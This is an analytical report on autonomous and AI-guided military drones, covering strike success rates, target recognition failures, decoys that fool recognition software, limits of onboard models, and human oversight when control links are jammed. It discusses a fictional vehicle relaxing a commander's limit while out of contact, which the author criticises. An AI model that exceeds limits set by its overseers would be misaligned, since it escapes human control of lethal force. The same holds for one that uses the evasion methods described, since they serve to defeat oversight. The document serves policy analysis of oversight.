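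The baseline hit rate depends heavily on which missions are counted. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who served with a Ukrainian drone team in late 2024 and early 2025, kept a tally, published in War on the Rocks, in which 43 per cent of sorties hit the intended target and detonated properly. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 per cent when he included missions the team had declined because of weather, technical problems or interference. An unnamed Ukrainian official quoted in GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* put the rate for manually flown drones in 2024 at 30–50 per cent. If a comparison counts declined missions for one type of drone but not the other, that difference could account for much of the apparent improvement.

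Most of the newer figures come from people selling the systems. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that, in preliminary results, his products had raised one brigade's success rate from 20 to 80 per cent. CSIS had also interviewed him, so his claim doesn't independently confirm the CSIS figure. A direct-hit rate of over 70 per cent for the Bumblebee, a quadcopter from a venture of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, comes from a sales pamphlet, according to DroneXL (2026).

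The TFL-1 results Velhan reports are more useful because they separate early trials from later combat. All of the first 10 launches hit their targets. After another brigade bought 100 modules, one of its pilots said roughly half of the first 20 combat strikes had succeeded. With so few strikes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent. A 50 per cent success rate is still far better than 10–20 per cent, but no better than the top of the range for skilled pilots.

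The technology has also improved since those reports. In 2025, the subheading of Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia* said that the drones couldn't hit moving trucks yet. By July 2026, *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) was describing relentless attacks on Russian supply convoys since the spring by fixed-wing drones with AI guidance. One of these, the Hornet, costs $6,000 and has a range of more than 100 kilometres, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. Videos of such attacks prove that the drones can hit trucks, but they aren't a reliable guide to how often, because military units have little reason to post the misses.

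Low prices help explain why armies haven't waited for better evidence. Velhan gives a price of $50 to $100 for a TFL-1, while the Carnegie Endowment gives $300 for the company's guidance modules. If a module raises success from 50 to 70 per cent, it pays for itself as long as it adds less than 40 per cent to the price of the drone. Even at $300, a module adds only 30 per cent to the price of a $1,000 drone.

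### Reaching a target and choosing one

All these rates describe how often a drone reaches a target that a person chose. A machine that has to work alone must succeed at two earlier tasks as well:

chance of success = chance of finding a target × chance of identifying it × chance of reaching it

If the chance of reaching the target is 75 per cent and the other two chances are 80 per cent each, the whole mission succeeds 48 per cent of the time. That calculation covers only missed opportunities. A machine that selects its own targets can also attack something it should have left alone, and the Ukrainian figures do not measure how often that would happen.

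In an invented example, a drone searches for missile launchers in an area that contains 5 launchers and 95 civilian trucks. Its software correctly flags 90 per cent of the launchers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the trucks, so it labels about 95 per cent of all the vehicles correctly. On average, it flags 4.5 launchers and 4.75 trucks. A drone that attacked the first vehicle it flagged would therefore be slightly more likely to hit a truck than a launcher. Better terminal guidance would make the drone more certain to hit the vehicle it had chosen, even if that vehicle was a truck.

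A human operator can make the same mistake, but may also have intelligence about where the launchers are, or notice that a truck is parked outside a shop. Some important distinctions may not be visible in the picture. The Carnegie Endowment lists those between working and destroyed enemy vehicles, combatants and non-combatants, and friend and foe. A label such as "van" doesn't establish whether a vehicle is a military target either, since Ukrainian drones attack vans that carry Russian military supplies.

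In 2025, Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that drones could tell a tank from a person, but that distinguishing a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one, or a soldier from a civilian, "has not been solved". One reason was that most of Ukraine's wartime footage came from cheap analogue cameras. The Institute for the Study of War, a US think tank, also found that drones with machine vision could not independently distinguish targets.

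Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which draws on more than a dozen interviews, found that the separate abilities were increasingly common but that no weapon combined them all. CSIS reached a similar conclusion in mid-2026, though it was uncertain about Russia's V2U. Abilities that work separately may not work when combined. For example, if the navigation software is wrong about the drone's position, the recognition software may find a good match for its target in the wrong village.

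Choosing a target for Ukraine's long-range attacks takes a lot of human work. The Lyutyi drone is reportedly responsible for up to 80 per cent of successful strikes on Russian oil refineries. One of its operators told CSIS that he usually receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages covering the target, the air defences and the route minute by minute. The final approach is still mainly manual, even though the target may be more than 1,250 kilometres away. According to the Kyiv Independent, there is no chance that Ukraine will soon let such drones choose their own targets, because the drones spend so long over Russian cities.

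In the test in the rain, a V-BAT first photographed the car from every angle and returned with the pictures, which the D4 used to find the same car. As a possible compromise, a person could in principle approve the particular object before the D4 took off, which would extend terminal guidance to 100 kilometres or more. The car would still have to be near where the V-BAT photographed it, and the D4 would have to reject any similar car nearby.

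### Unfamiliar conditions and deception

Recognition software learns from examples. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in those examples and the conditions of use. A model trained on summer footage may do badly in snow, and one trained on pictures from a good camera may do badly with a poor one. The software will often still produce a label, sometimes with a high confidence score, so a drone set to fall back when the score is low may carry on.

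More data helps, but militaries have much less of the right kind than civilian companies do. The Carnegie Endowment compares them with the driverless-car company Waymo, whose latest dataset covers more than 500,000 hours of driving in the places where its cars operate. Even with this data, Waymo still uses remote staff to help cars in difficult situations. No military has comparable data for a future battlefield. In 2024, a US Army official described the Army's data as scattered and unlabelled.

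Even well-chosen training data can have side effects. In one case the Carnegie Endowment cites, training autonomous vehicles on crashes led them to swerve so aggressively that they crashed more often. A military that retrains a drone to fix one failure therefore has to check whether the retraining has introduced another.

An enemy can also create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Russian and Ukrainian forces use inflatable and plywood copies of weapons, fake bunkers, smokescreens and cloaks that hide body heat. US Marines got past a surveillance camera that used AI by moving under cardboard boxes or posing as trees. A person might well have noticed a moving box, but the software had apparently learned to recognize walking people but not people in boxes. China is reportedly training its soldiers to corrupt enemy data and exploit weaknesses in algorithms.

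On decoys, CSIS says that AI can pick up details that humans miss, but also that decoys confuse recognition software as well as human operators. Both can be true, because software trained to spot existing decoys may still be fooled by new ones. Ukrainian engineers respond by frequently retraining their models on new battlefield data.

That cycle of correction depends on a working link, which lets an operator who notices a decoy abort the attack and warn other crews. Once the link is cut, nobody can do either, and if the drone destroys itself on a plywood tank, its crew may count the flight as a success. An average success rate from earlier missions is a poor guide here, because the enemy will repeat whatever caused the failures.

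### What fits on a drone

Large general-purpose AI models, like those behind chatbots, could help with some of these problems. They can interpret a picture together with written instructions, so they might take account of a mission plan or an unusual scene. *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, a November 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that they can make complex decisions in context. But they have not yet been shown to perform reliably in variable conditions, and they are too slow for many drone tasks. Smaller, narrower models are fast but can't handle many of those decisions.

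Memory is one constraint, because a computer normally has to hold all of a model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, in memory. At two bytes each, 11 billion parameters take up 22 gigabytes and 256 million take up about half a gigabyte. Engineers can compress the larger model to about 5.5 gigabytes by using half a byte per parameter, though this usually makes it less accurate. A more capable chip is also heavier and uses more power, which shortens a small drone's flight.

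Slow decisions are harder to work around. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) tested text-generating models on a small computer board. The fastest took about four seconds for each decision, and another took about 17. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 110 metres in four seconds and 470 metres in 17, roughly the whole distance over which a TFL-1 steers. The paper is about occasional mission decisions, such as whether to turn back, not flight control. Even so, a drone that waits 17 seconds for a decision in a strong wind keeps following its old plan and using up its battery.

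*Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (2026) used a flight simulator to compare models with unlimited cloud computing and the same models on limited hardware. With the cloud, models of 8 billion and 11 billion parameters produced continuous routes. On the limited hardware, the larger model took more than 31 seconds on average to respond, and the delays left the drone hovering in small loops and drifting out of position. Simple flight-control software kept the drone stable, but the drone couldn't continue its mission.

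Compact models can respond much faster. Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built one with 256 million parameters for an Nvidia Jetson, a small computer common on drones. Its fast mode produces short steering instructions, and its slower mode describes the scene and any hazards. This division is sensible because steering can't wait for a long description. But an attack may depend on the slower mode's judgement of the scene, which faster steering doesn't improve.

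The most capable models therefore usually run on remote computers. *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (2026), a survey of drones that follow spoken or written instructions, finds that most methods rely on a computer on the ground that sends commands over a link. An enemy who jams that link cuts the drone off from its best software as well as its operator. GovAI expects militaries to use both onboard and remote models, with sophisticated autonomy appearing first on remote computers and on small numbers of large, expensive aircraft, while mass-produced drones carry more limited models.

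GovAI estimates that most drones will be unable to carry a model as capable as the best current ones for at least one to three years, assuming hardware limits stay the same and models keep getting more efficient at the present rate. The estimate covers only when a drone could physically carry such a model, not whether the model would run fast enough or do the drone's tasks well. It broadly agrees with the Carnegie Endowment's assessment, but the two are not fully independent, because Jake Steckler, who wrote the Carnegie paper, is a research scholar at GovAI.

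GovAI advises the US military to keep training large numbers of drone pilots in the meantime. It also expects militaries to field less robust autonomous systems anyway, especially for non-lethal tasks and in places without civilians or friendly forces. A commander who relies on a place being empty has to confirm that before launch, and the place has to stay empty until the drone arrives.

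## Why does losing the link raise the need for trust?

An operator with a working control link never has to rely on a machine for long without checking it. Suppose a drone is searching for a mobile missile launcher. The operator can let it navigate for ten minutes, compare the camera picture with a map, and let it carry on. If the drone flags a fuel truck as the launcher, the operator can look more closely, spot the mistake and tell the drone to keep searching. Each check also adds evidence about how the drone is performing that day.

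Without a link, the operator has to decide at launch whether to trust the drone to navigate, choose a target vehicle and attack it. The evidence for that decision has to come from tests, simulations and earlier missions, and conditions may have changed since then (distribution shift).

David Danks, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, says in Increment's undated interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?* that a person should look at the weapon and its surroundings before the mission and decide whether it may start, because nobody may be able to recall it later. An off switch that works in flight would help, but Danks points out that the enemy would try hard to use it too. Coded orders make that harder, but they don't help if the enemy is jamming the signal.

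An operator who makes a decision before launch also has to assume that conditions will stay roughly as expected. Danks thinks engineers are good at building AI systems that work reliably in a particular context, but not necessarily ones that can identify their context or detect that it has changed. An operator with a link can notice the change, but once the link is cut, the machine has to detect for itself that it has left the conditions it was approved for.

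### How reliable does the machine have to be?

A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability that the machine acts correctly, B the value of a correct action, and C the cost of an error that nobody corrects. The operator stops a share r of the errors in time. A stopped error costs nothing, and neither does staying at home. Then

expected value of launching = pB − (1 − p)(1 − r)C

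Launching beats not launching when this is above zero, which happens when

p > (1 − r)C ÷ (B + (1 − r)C)

Set B at 1, so that C measures how many times worse an error is than a correct action is good. The machine then has to act correctly at least this often:

| Share of errors the operator stops | If an error costs 20 | If an error costs 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 66.7% | 90.9% |
| 30% | 93.3% | 98.6% |
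| None | 95.2% | 99.0% |

If the harm from an error is set at 20, losing a good supervisor raises the threshold from 67 to 95 per cent, so a commander could accept only one error in 21 launches instead of one in three. If the harm is set at 100, the threshold rises from 91 to 99 per cent, and the acceptable error rate falls from one in 11 to one in 101. The acceptable rate falls by a larger factor in the second case, about nine compared with seven, even though the threshold rises by fewer percentage points.

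A working link reduces the need for trust only if the operator can supervise effectively. If an error does 20 times as much harm as a success does good, an operator who catches 30 per cent of errors lowers the threshold only from 95 per cent to 93 per cent. To catch more, operators need a clear picture of the situation, enough time and enough attention, and there is evidence that they often lack these.

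In a contested environment, the link may also come and go. If an operator who would normally catch 90 per cent of errors has a link only half the time, the share caught falls to 45 per cent and the threshold is 92 per cent. This is optimistic because it assumes that errors and lost connections happen independently, but the link is most likely to fail just before an attack.

The model leaves out several things, including that operators sometimes stop correct attacks. If an operator who catches 90 per cent of errors also stops 20 per cent of correct attacks, the threshold rises from 67 to 71 per cent. An operator who stops 30 per cent of all attacks at random leaves the threshold at 95 per cent, the same as with no operator, because supervision lowers it only when the operator can tell correct attacks from mistaken ones.

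The calculation also treats p, the probability that the machine acts correctly, as a known number, but a commander has only an estimate. Suppose a machine acts correctly 98 per cent of the time in tests. The commander gives an 80 per cent chance that the battlefield resembles the tests and a 20 per cent chance that new decoys will cut the figure to 60 per cent. The average is about 90 per cent. That easily clears the threshold for a machine with a good supervisor but falls short of the threshold for one without, even though the test score clears both.

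An average also does not show that drones running the same software can all fail together, so a commander who cannot risk a single disastrous day would want a higher threshold than the formula gives. The law also forbids some attacks even when the formula favours them. Finally, the formula omits the consequences of not acting, and this omission matters most to the case for autonomy.

### The same facts on both sides

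Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) considers lost communications both the strongest case for autonomy and the situation in which unsupervised lethal attacks are most dangerous. This is partly because nobody can step in, and partly because an enemy able to cut the link will probably also use deception, so the machine is likely to meet conditions its training didn't cover.

In the model, jamming reduces r to zero, which raises the threshold, while the enemy's decoys and false signals reduce p. A machine that acts correctly 96 per cent of the time on a quiet test range would just clear the 95 per cent threshold. If deception cut that rate to 90 per cent, the machine would fall below the threshold when nobody could correct its errors.

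ARI gives an example from Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme. Its software had been trained mainly on images of the Middle East, and was of little use for monitoring refugees in Ukraine after Russia's 2022 invasion until the programme added new satellite images. People working with the output could discover the problem, but a weapon out of contact might have destroyed itself on the wrong target before anyone did.

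This argument is in tension with another claim in ARI's paper, that people supervising a weapon that can fire by itself tend to become rubber stamps under pressure. If that is right, r was already low before the link failed, and losing the link makes less difference than the argument suggests. Such weapons would then need to be nearly as reliable with a weak supervisor as with none. ARI could accept this, since it would rather have a person approve each attack than watch for mistakes.

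ARI quotes the autonomous weapons researcher Paul Scharre, who wrote in 2016 that people could often remain in charge of authorising targets without manoeuvring the weapon. Terminal guidance already works this way, so ARI's argument is weaker when applied to it.

### What staying at home costs

Refusing to launch can also get people killed, because an enemy launcher that nobody attacks may fire on a city. A pilot sent to destroy it may die too. These risks are the best reply to ARI, whose paper quotes the Defense Science Board on autonomy's potential to put fewer troops in danger and make otherwise impossible missions possible. *Robots and Respect*, a paper in *Ethics & International Affairs*, finds something ethically wrong with autonomous targeting but grants that the case for it in some restricted domains is stronger than critics usually admit.

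*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) gives a fictional example in which a wounded soldier needs immediate surgery, but enemy air defences make it too dangerous to send an aircraft. A conventional evacuation would take other soldiers out of the battle and put more of them at risk, so the commander sends the casualty to hospital in a driverless ground vehicle. If the soldier would die without this evacuation, keeping the vehicle back because it might fail would not be cautious.

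The model can account for this by counting the lives a correct action saves as part of its value, B. If B rises from 1 to 5 and the harm from an error stays at 20, the threshold without a link falls from 95 to 80 per cent. If B is 20, it falls to 50 per cent. Losing the link still raises the threshold a great deal. When B is 5, the threshold is 80 per cent without a link, but it would be 29 per cent with a link to a supervisor who catches 90 per cent of errors.

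Where a crew could fly the mission, the machine has to be a better choice than both sending the crew and doing nothing. Suppose that B is 5, the crew would act correctly 98 per cent of the time, and there is a 10 per cent chance of losing the crew, which is given a weight of 20, the same as a wrong attack. The unsupervised machine is then the better choice if it acts correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. At exactly 90 per cent, 100 missions by machine would spare about ten crews and produce about eight more wrong attacks than 100 missions by crew.

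The reply is therefore a serious one, but those eight attacks may kill people who never agreed to take part. The sum gives their deaths the same weight as the crew's, although the crew accepted some risk by joining up. The evacuation is easier to justify, because the person most exposed to the vehicle's mistakes is also the one it might save. If the soldier would otherwise die, even an unreliable vehicle may be worth sending, unless it would give away the unit's position. To make the same argument for an unsupervised strike, a commander needs evidence that waiting would lead to deaths and that a safer method wouldn't work.

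### Can anyone trust a machine?

People rely on a bridge to carry their weight, but few would say it had betrayed them if it collapsed. Trust between people usually includes beliefs about the other person's intentions. If trust is only a willingness to depend on something, an operator can trust a drone. It is harder to say whether that kind of trust is enough once nobody can supervise the drone.

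Roff and Danks (2018), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that trust in truly autonomous weapons must rest on more than predictability or reliability. Trust of that kind suits any piece of equipment, but in their view an autonomous weapon won't be predictable enough in the changing conditions of war. Soldiers would need something closer to the trust they have in each other, based on understanding the weapon's values, beliefs and dispositions. The paper finds that soldiers have no way to develop this deeper trust, given how militaries buy weapons, train with them and deploy them.

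In their undated slides, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks distinguish thin trust from thick trust. Thin trust means knowing what the other party will do, and it works only in familiar situations. Thick trust also helps in new situations, because it means knowing why the other party will act as they do. Soldiers need only thin trust in a rifle but thick trust in one another, since training can't cover every situation they will face together. An autonomous weapon adapts too much for thin trust, and soldiers are unlikely to know the reasons for what it does, as thick trust requires. Roff and Danks conclude, paradoxically, that more autonomy leads to less trust, at least for weapons of the near future.

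The argument concerns weapons that can make plans and respond to changing context. A drone with terminal guidance is much closer to ordinary equipment, so thin trust may be enough for it. Even with a more capable machine, the operator doesn't need to predict everything. In the Increment interview, Danks imagines telling a robot to clear a room of hostile forces without knowing how it will move or whom it will consider hostile. An operator could accept not knowing the robot's path, but would need to know whom it will attack. Thin trust could be enough if the operator can predict the behavior that matters, though proving that may be very difficult.

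Thick trust is also a problem because, as the slides acknowledge, human ideas of reasons, beliefs and desires may not fit these machines, particularly ones that learn. When a soldier says that a drone "wants to protect civilians", this may be little more than a convenient description of its past behaviour. That description could lead the soldier to expect restraint in a situation where the drone has never shown any.

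*Trust in AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats trust in AI as a set of expectations about the system's behaviour, without assuming that the system has intentions or morals. It adds that good performance alone won't produce the right level of trust, because training, leadership and command structures matter too. This account is more useful than the one in *Trust or Bust*, a review of 45 studies by Cools and Maathuis (2024). *Trust or Bust* describes trust in autonomous weapons as depending on whether people see them as tools, which only need to be reliable, or as moral agents, which have to meet a higher standard. But the label doesn't change how a weapon behaves under jamming, and a commander who sees it purely as a tool can still demand 99 per cent reliability.

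McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that AI developers tend to talk about trust, which involves accepting some uncertainty about what a system will do, while legal debates are mostly about control, meaning that a responsible person can reliably guide the system. When the link fails, any remaining control has to come from limits that people set before launch, and the operator has to trust the machine to keep to them.

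### Operators as animal handlers

Roff and Danks suggest giving each autonomous weapon a specialist handler, as armies do with dogs. They also propose that the weapon train with its whole unit or go on low-stakes missions first, and that militaries change how they develop and buy such weapons. All three changes might be necessary.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, extends the comparison with dog handlers, arguing that trust in opaque AI can come from familiarity rather than transparency. Soldiers cannot see inside a combat dog's mind, but they work with it because they have learned how it behaves and when it is likely to misbehave. Wood proposes that an AI system's handlers join engineers in training it, seeing its mistakes and deliberately trying to trick it. The handlers would then decide when it is safe to "take off the leash", answer for the results and help investigate failures.

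One practical advantage of the proposal is that a handler who has spent weeks fooling a recognition system knows more about its weaknesses than someone who has only read the manual. Another is that a particular person has the job of refusing to launch. Wood also borrows a distinction from the researchers Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman between performance trust (is it capable and reliable?) and moral trust (is it sincere and ethical?). A weapon might hit enemy vehicles very reliably while taking no account of the civilians beside them. A high hit rate is therefore not the same as a high p in the launch model, because acting correctly sometimes means holding fire.

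Wood lists several ways in which machines differ from dogs:

- One dog's mistake stays with that dog, but networked machines can repeat an error across many weapons.
- Dogs fail through fear or frenzy, while AI fails because of programming errors, bad or poisoned data, or electronic attack, so handlers must learn different warning signs.
- A dog can show sincerity, and it is unclear how an AI system could.
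- Handlers may become too attached to machines that are supposed to be expendable. Wood cites a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

Familiarity can also produce confidence without accuracy. Wood argues that pet owners often trust their animals more than an animal psychologist would, but concedes in a footnote that this doesn't always make owners better at predicting what the animals will do. Some technical knowledge is also necessary. A handler who feels sure of a drone after months of successful exercises could be overtrusting it, which is most dangerous when no one can intervene.

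The comparison with a dog handler is weakest when the link fails. A dog handler is normally close enough to see the dog hesitate and call it back, but a drone's handler would see nothing after the link was cut and could use their experience with the drone only when deciding whether to launch it. Software also changes faster than a dog does, and an update can make a drone behave differently, so the handler would have to get to know it again. Wood stresses that new environments will always be difficult for AI, and a good handler who took that seriously might often refuse to send a drone into one.

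### Subordinates who act on a commander's intent

Armies already send people on missions where nobody can supervise them. They do this through mission command, an approach that began in the Prussian army and that NATO has adopted. The commander explains the mission's purpose, general method and desired result, together called the commander's intent, and subordinates work out the details. If they lose contact, they are supposed to do what the commander would want in the new situation. The US Army's principles for mission command include competence, mutual trust, shared understanding and disciplined initiative (Adam Ropelewski, *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War*, Modern War Institute, 2026).

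James Sturim, in an opinion piece in the same journal, wants machines to show similar initiative. Conventional software would stop if an expected "go" signal never came. Sturim would like the machine to consider whether its equipment has failed, its operator has been hurt or a fight has broken out unexpectedly. It could then test its own systems, try another radio channel or move to a better position, within limits set in advance.

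These are sensible responses, partly because none of them involves an attack. Silence from the operator would be a poor reason for a weapon to start one, because the operator may have decided not to give the order, or the enemy may be jamming the link to provoke a mistake. A person in the same position might also guess wrong, but would usually understand that opening fire is a different kind of decision from moving to a better position, even if both are ways of carrying on.

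A soldier also knows many things that nobody has to put in the orders. If a patrol sent to destroy a building finds it full of refugees, the soldiers should realise that the commander didn't know about them. A machine will respond properly only if its designers foresaw something similar or its training happens to cover it. In a paper for the Association of the US Army (AUSA), Robert Bunker finds that mission command developed solely with people in mind. According to AUSA, he notes that machines lack morals and emotions and don't understand honour, integrity or self-sacrifice.

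People also misread orders and commit war crimes, so this doesn't prove a human subordinate would always be safer. But armies have long experience of how people fail, and can select, train and punish them accordingly. They have far less experience of machines that interpret a commander's intent.

### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues nevertheless think that mission command can be adapted for machines. They want "meaningful human command" to replace "meaningful human control", a common phrase in debates about autonomous weapons. They define control as a relationship in which a person can oversee what a system does and intervene. They argue that such control conflicts with the purpose of autonomy and gives an enemy a link to attack. Under meaningful human command, a person would set the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and the machine would decide how to carry out the mission.

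The difference is partly in wording. Danks uses "meaningful human control" to mean a person's informed decision to start a mission, which requires no link afterwards. Someone who uses this definition can accept much of what Hepworth and colleagues propose and still call it meaningful human control.

The paper rules out mutual trust because a machine can't trust its commander. It instead proposes "functional confidence", a one-way confidence that the machine will perform within defined limits. It suggests that this may be enough in its fictional evacuation, provided that reliability and human oversight are maintained. But once the link is lost, the commander can no longer oversee the machine during the mission.

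The story shows the difficulty. The commander tells the vehicle to send a message with a recommendation if a change of route adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but it is in a radio dead zone and takes the detour immediately. Partway through the detour, the message reaches the commander, who approves the decision. Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, because the vehicle served the larger purpose of saving the soldier.

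It was probably the right choice for an ambulance. But the vehicle relaxed a limit because it could not reach the person who had set it, and the commander approved the change too late to have stopped it. An attack drone using the same logic might leave its approved area to pursue a target and request permission afterwards. In a denied environment, limits on a weapon have to hold without anyone enforcing them. The commander would need to say in advance which limits the machine may relax, such as travel time, and which it may never relax, such as the area where it may attack.

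The paper also names communication as one of its three main requirements. Much of the communication can happen before departure, when the commander explains the mission and the machine reports back its interpretation of the instructions. But in the story, the vehicle also sends regular updates and is out of contact only briefly. Meaningful human command looks more convincing for such a mission than for a deep strike with no contact for an hour.

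The term "advance control directive" comes from *Meaningful human command* (Devitt, 2023). It resembles an advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they became unable to decide for themselves. Under an advance control directive, commanders would authorise particular actions by an autonomous system before a mission, with expert advice and without time pressure. They would also need extensive experience with the system in exercises, trials and simulations, which could slow down fast events or speed up slow ones so that people could follow each decision.

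Devitt treats trust between people and AI as a contract that must be explicit. Trusting the system means believing it will keep to the agreed terms, which investigators can examine if something goes wrong. This suits a denied environment better than the other comparisons because it assumes from the start that the person won't be available. It also gives commanders something more definite to approve than a handler's instinct or a general statement of intent.

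The medical comparison fails on consent, however, because patients make directives about their own bodies, while a commander's directive puts other people at risk, including civilians who have no say in it. Doctors can also use their judgement when a patient's wishes don't quite fit the situation, but a machine out of contact has to apply the terms by itself. Devitt acknowledges that a contract may not explain everything an AI system does, leaves open whether such systems can be predictable enough, and doesn't specify what a directive should prohibit. An enemy would also have a reason to study the terms and create situations they don't cover, a problem that people who write directives for hospitals don't face.

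## What do studies show about how much operators trust these systems?

Before a military sends a machine out of contact, its operators need to judge correctly how far to trust it. Some studies measure stated trust by asking people how much they trust a system or which system they would choose. Others measure reliance by observing whether people use the system or follow its advice. The results can differ because, according to Lee and See, trust leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. Most of the evidence is about stated trust, and much of it concerns machines that are simpler, or under closer human control, than a drone that searches for targets by itself.

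### Troops who direct air strikes

The best-known survey is about drones flown by human pilots. In 2014 and early 2015, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald questioned American joint terminal attack controllers, who call in and control air strikes from the ground, and joint fires observers, who supply the controllers with targeting information. Schneider and Macdonald (2016), in *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate*, report about 500 surveys and interviews, while Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, report about 450. Respondents chose between crewed aircraft and drones in scenarios involving risk to the aircrew, the troops on the ground, the mission or civilians, so their answers show stated trust.

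The published figures come from the two researchers' article in Foreign Affairs, which their critics quote. Almost 90 per cent of respondents preferred a crewed aircraft when the enemy was nearby and the risk of friendly fire was high, according to *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018). When both the aircrew and the ground troops were at high risk, 63 per cent preferred one, according to *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018).

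Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that a drone can complete a mission, from trust, the willingness to use it for that mission. A controller could believe that a drone would hit the target and still be unwilling to use it. Controllers said they wanted a "warm fuzzy", the reassurance of dealing with a pilot who was also in danger. In interviews, they preferred one crewed A-10, a slow attack aircraft that supports ground troops, to ten remotely piloted A-10s.

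Askonas and Howard reply that a cavalryman in 1913 might have preferred one horse to ten horseless carriages. This is a fair point about familiarity, since nobody had worked with a remotely piloted A-10. But the question compared manned and remotely piloted versions of the same aircraft, so the answers are some evidence that controllers cared where the pilot was, not only what the aircraft could do.

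Askonas and Howard also suspected that most respondents had barely worked with drones. Macdonald and Schneider published figures the following month that partly address this. On average, 20 per cent of the strikes that respondents had controlled involved drones, though many respondents may still have had no experience with them. Those with an above-average share were slightly more favourable to drones, but a gap at least that large would appear about 31 per cent of the time if experience made no difference. Support for drones was twice as high among controllers who had more contact than usual with drone crews, and a gap at least that large would appear about 11 per cent of the time if contact made no difference. Familiarity may have helped, but the survey can't establish that it did.

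Anderson and colleagues, who include Predator and Reaper pilots, object mainly to who took part. Observers aren't certified to control strikes. About half of the Marine Corps' controllers were themselves aircrew from crewed aircraft, which might have made them favour those aircraft. The researchers also used snowball sampling, in which each participant suggests others, so the answers may reflect a few circles of friends. A random sample of 450 people would give the 63 per cent figure a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, but no such margin applies to a snowball sample.

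Anderson and colleagues also compare the survey with what troops did. In the battle for Sirte in Libya, more than 70 per cent of Reaper strikes were "danger close", meaning near enough to friendly forces to put them at significant risk, and some landed within 25 metres of them. In Manbij in Syria, Predators and Reapers carried out about 40 per cent of the coalition's strikes. These figures show that controllers were willing to rely on drones in just the situations where respondents had said they preferred a crewed aircraft.

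The strikes don't show which aircraft the controllers would have preferred. A unit under fire may take whatever aircraft is overhead, and a small missile from a Reaper may be the only weapon that won't hit friendly troops. Anderson and colleagues answer that crewed fighters were often available too, and that strikes by both kinds of aircraft grew together. This makes it less likely that controllers were generally reluctant to use drones, but it doesn't rule out reluctance in particular strikes. The battles also came during or after the survey, so attitudes may have changed.

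The friendly-fire record doesn't obviously support the respondents' fears either. Askonas and Howard count one documented case in which an American drone hit US troops in Iraq or Afghanistan, compared with dozens involving crewed aircraft. They accept that the comparison is inexact because there were many more crewed aircraft.

*Why Drones Are Still the Future of War* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, accepts that the research identified real limitations in the drones of the time but predicts that troops will learn to trust them. The survey is good evidence that the group it questioned preferred crewed aircraft at the time, but weak evidence about American troops in general or about attitudes today. It is even weaker evidence about autonomy, because a controller working with a Reaper talks by radio to a human crew, and respondents largely doubted whether a distant crew would care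 enough. A machine that has lost its link has no crew to talk to. Troops might trust it less for that reason, or judge it by different standards.

### F-16 pilots and the system that takes over

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of an F-16 that is about to hit the ground. It rolls the wings level, pulls up hard and returns control to the pilot. It is mainly meant to save pilots who have become disoriented or have passed out under high g-forces. These pilots depend on the system when they can't supervise it, which makes this the closest parallel in the research to a drone that has lost its link.

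Pilots initially didn't want the automated crash-avoidance system, which was in development by 1983. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from a society of air-safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance" despite the lives the system might save. Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, found that some people in the Air Force thought good pilots didn't crash and so wouldn't need such a system. Its supporters eventually promoted it as an improvement for combat as well as for safety.

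In *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) surveyed 15 experimental test pilots online and then interviewed each for 20 to 60 minutes to find out what had changed pilots' minds about the system. The biggest influence on their trust was that the system avoided false alarms.

The developers used pilots' own behaviour to decide when the automatic recovery should act. In flight tests, pilots flew towards the ground, pulled up when they reached the limit of what felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety. The results gave the developers a window in which a recovery would be late enough not to annoy the pilot but early enough to save the aircraft. Koltai and colleagues report that the system acts when 1.5 seconds remain, in which time an F-16 flying at 250 metres a second covers 375 metres. Pilots said the system never acted before they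 would have pulled up themselves.

False alarms matter so much because they can far outnumber rescues. As a hypothetical example, suppose one flight in 50,000 would end in a crash without the system, and the system interferes needlessly on one flight in 500. Even if it prevents every crash, pilots will experience 100 needless interventions for every rescue. A pilot who finds this intolerable can switch the system off and lose its protection.

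The system's reliability, its predictability and the people behind it also influenced pilots' trust. Its designers aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of crash that had happened in the past, and the test pilots had seen it work. Two arrows on the pilot's display move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point where the system will act, so pilots can see a recovery coming. The system performs the same recovery that pilots learn in training. Koltai and colleagues, who studied the same group, found that pilots who thought well of the system's engineers trusted it more even before flying with it. They also found that pilots were more willing to trust a new technology when a fellow pilot presented it.

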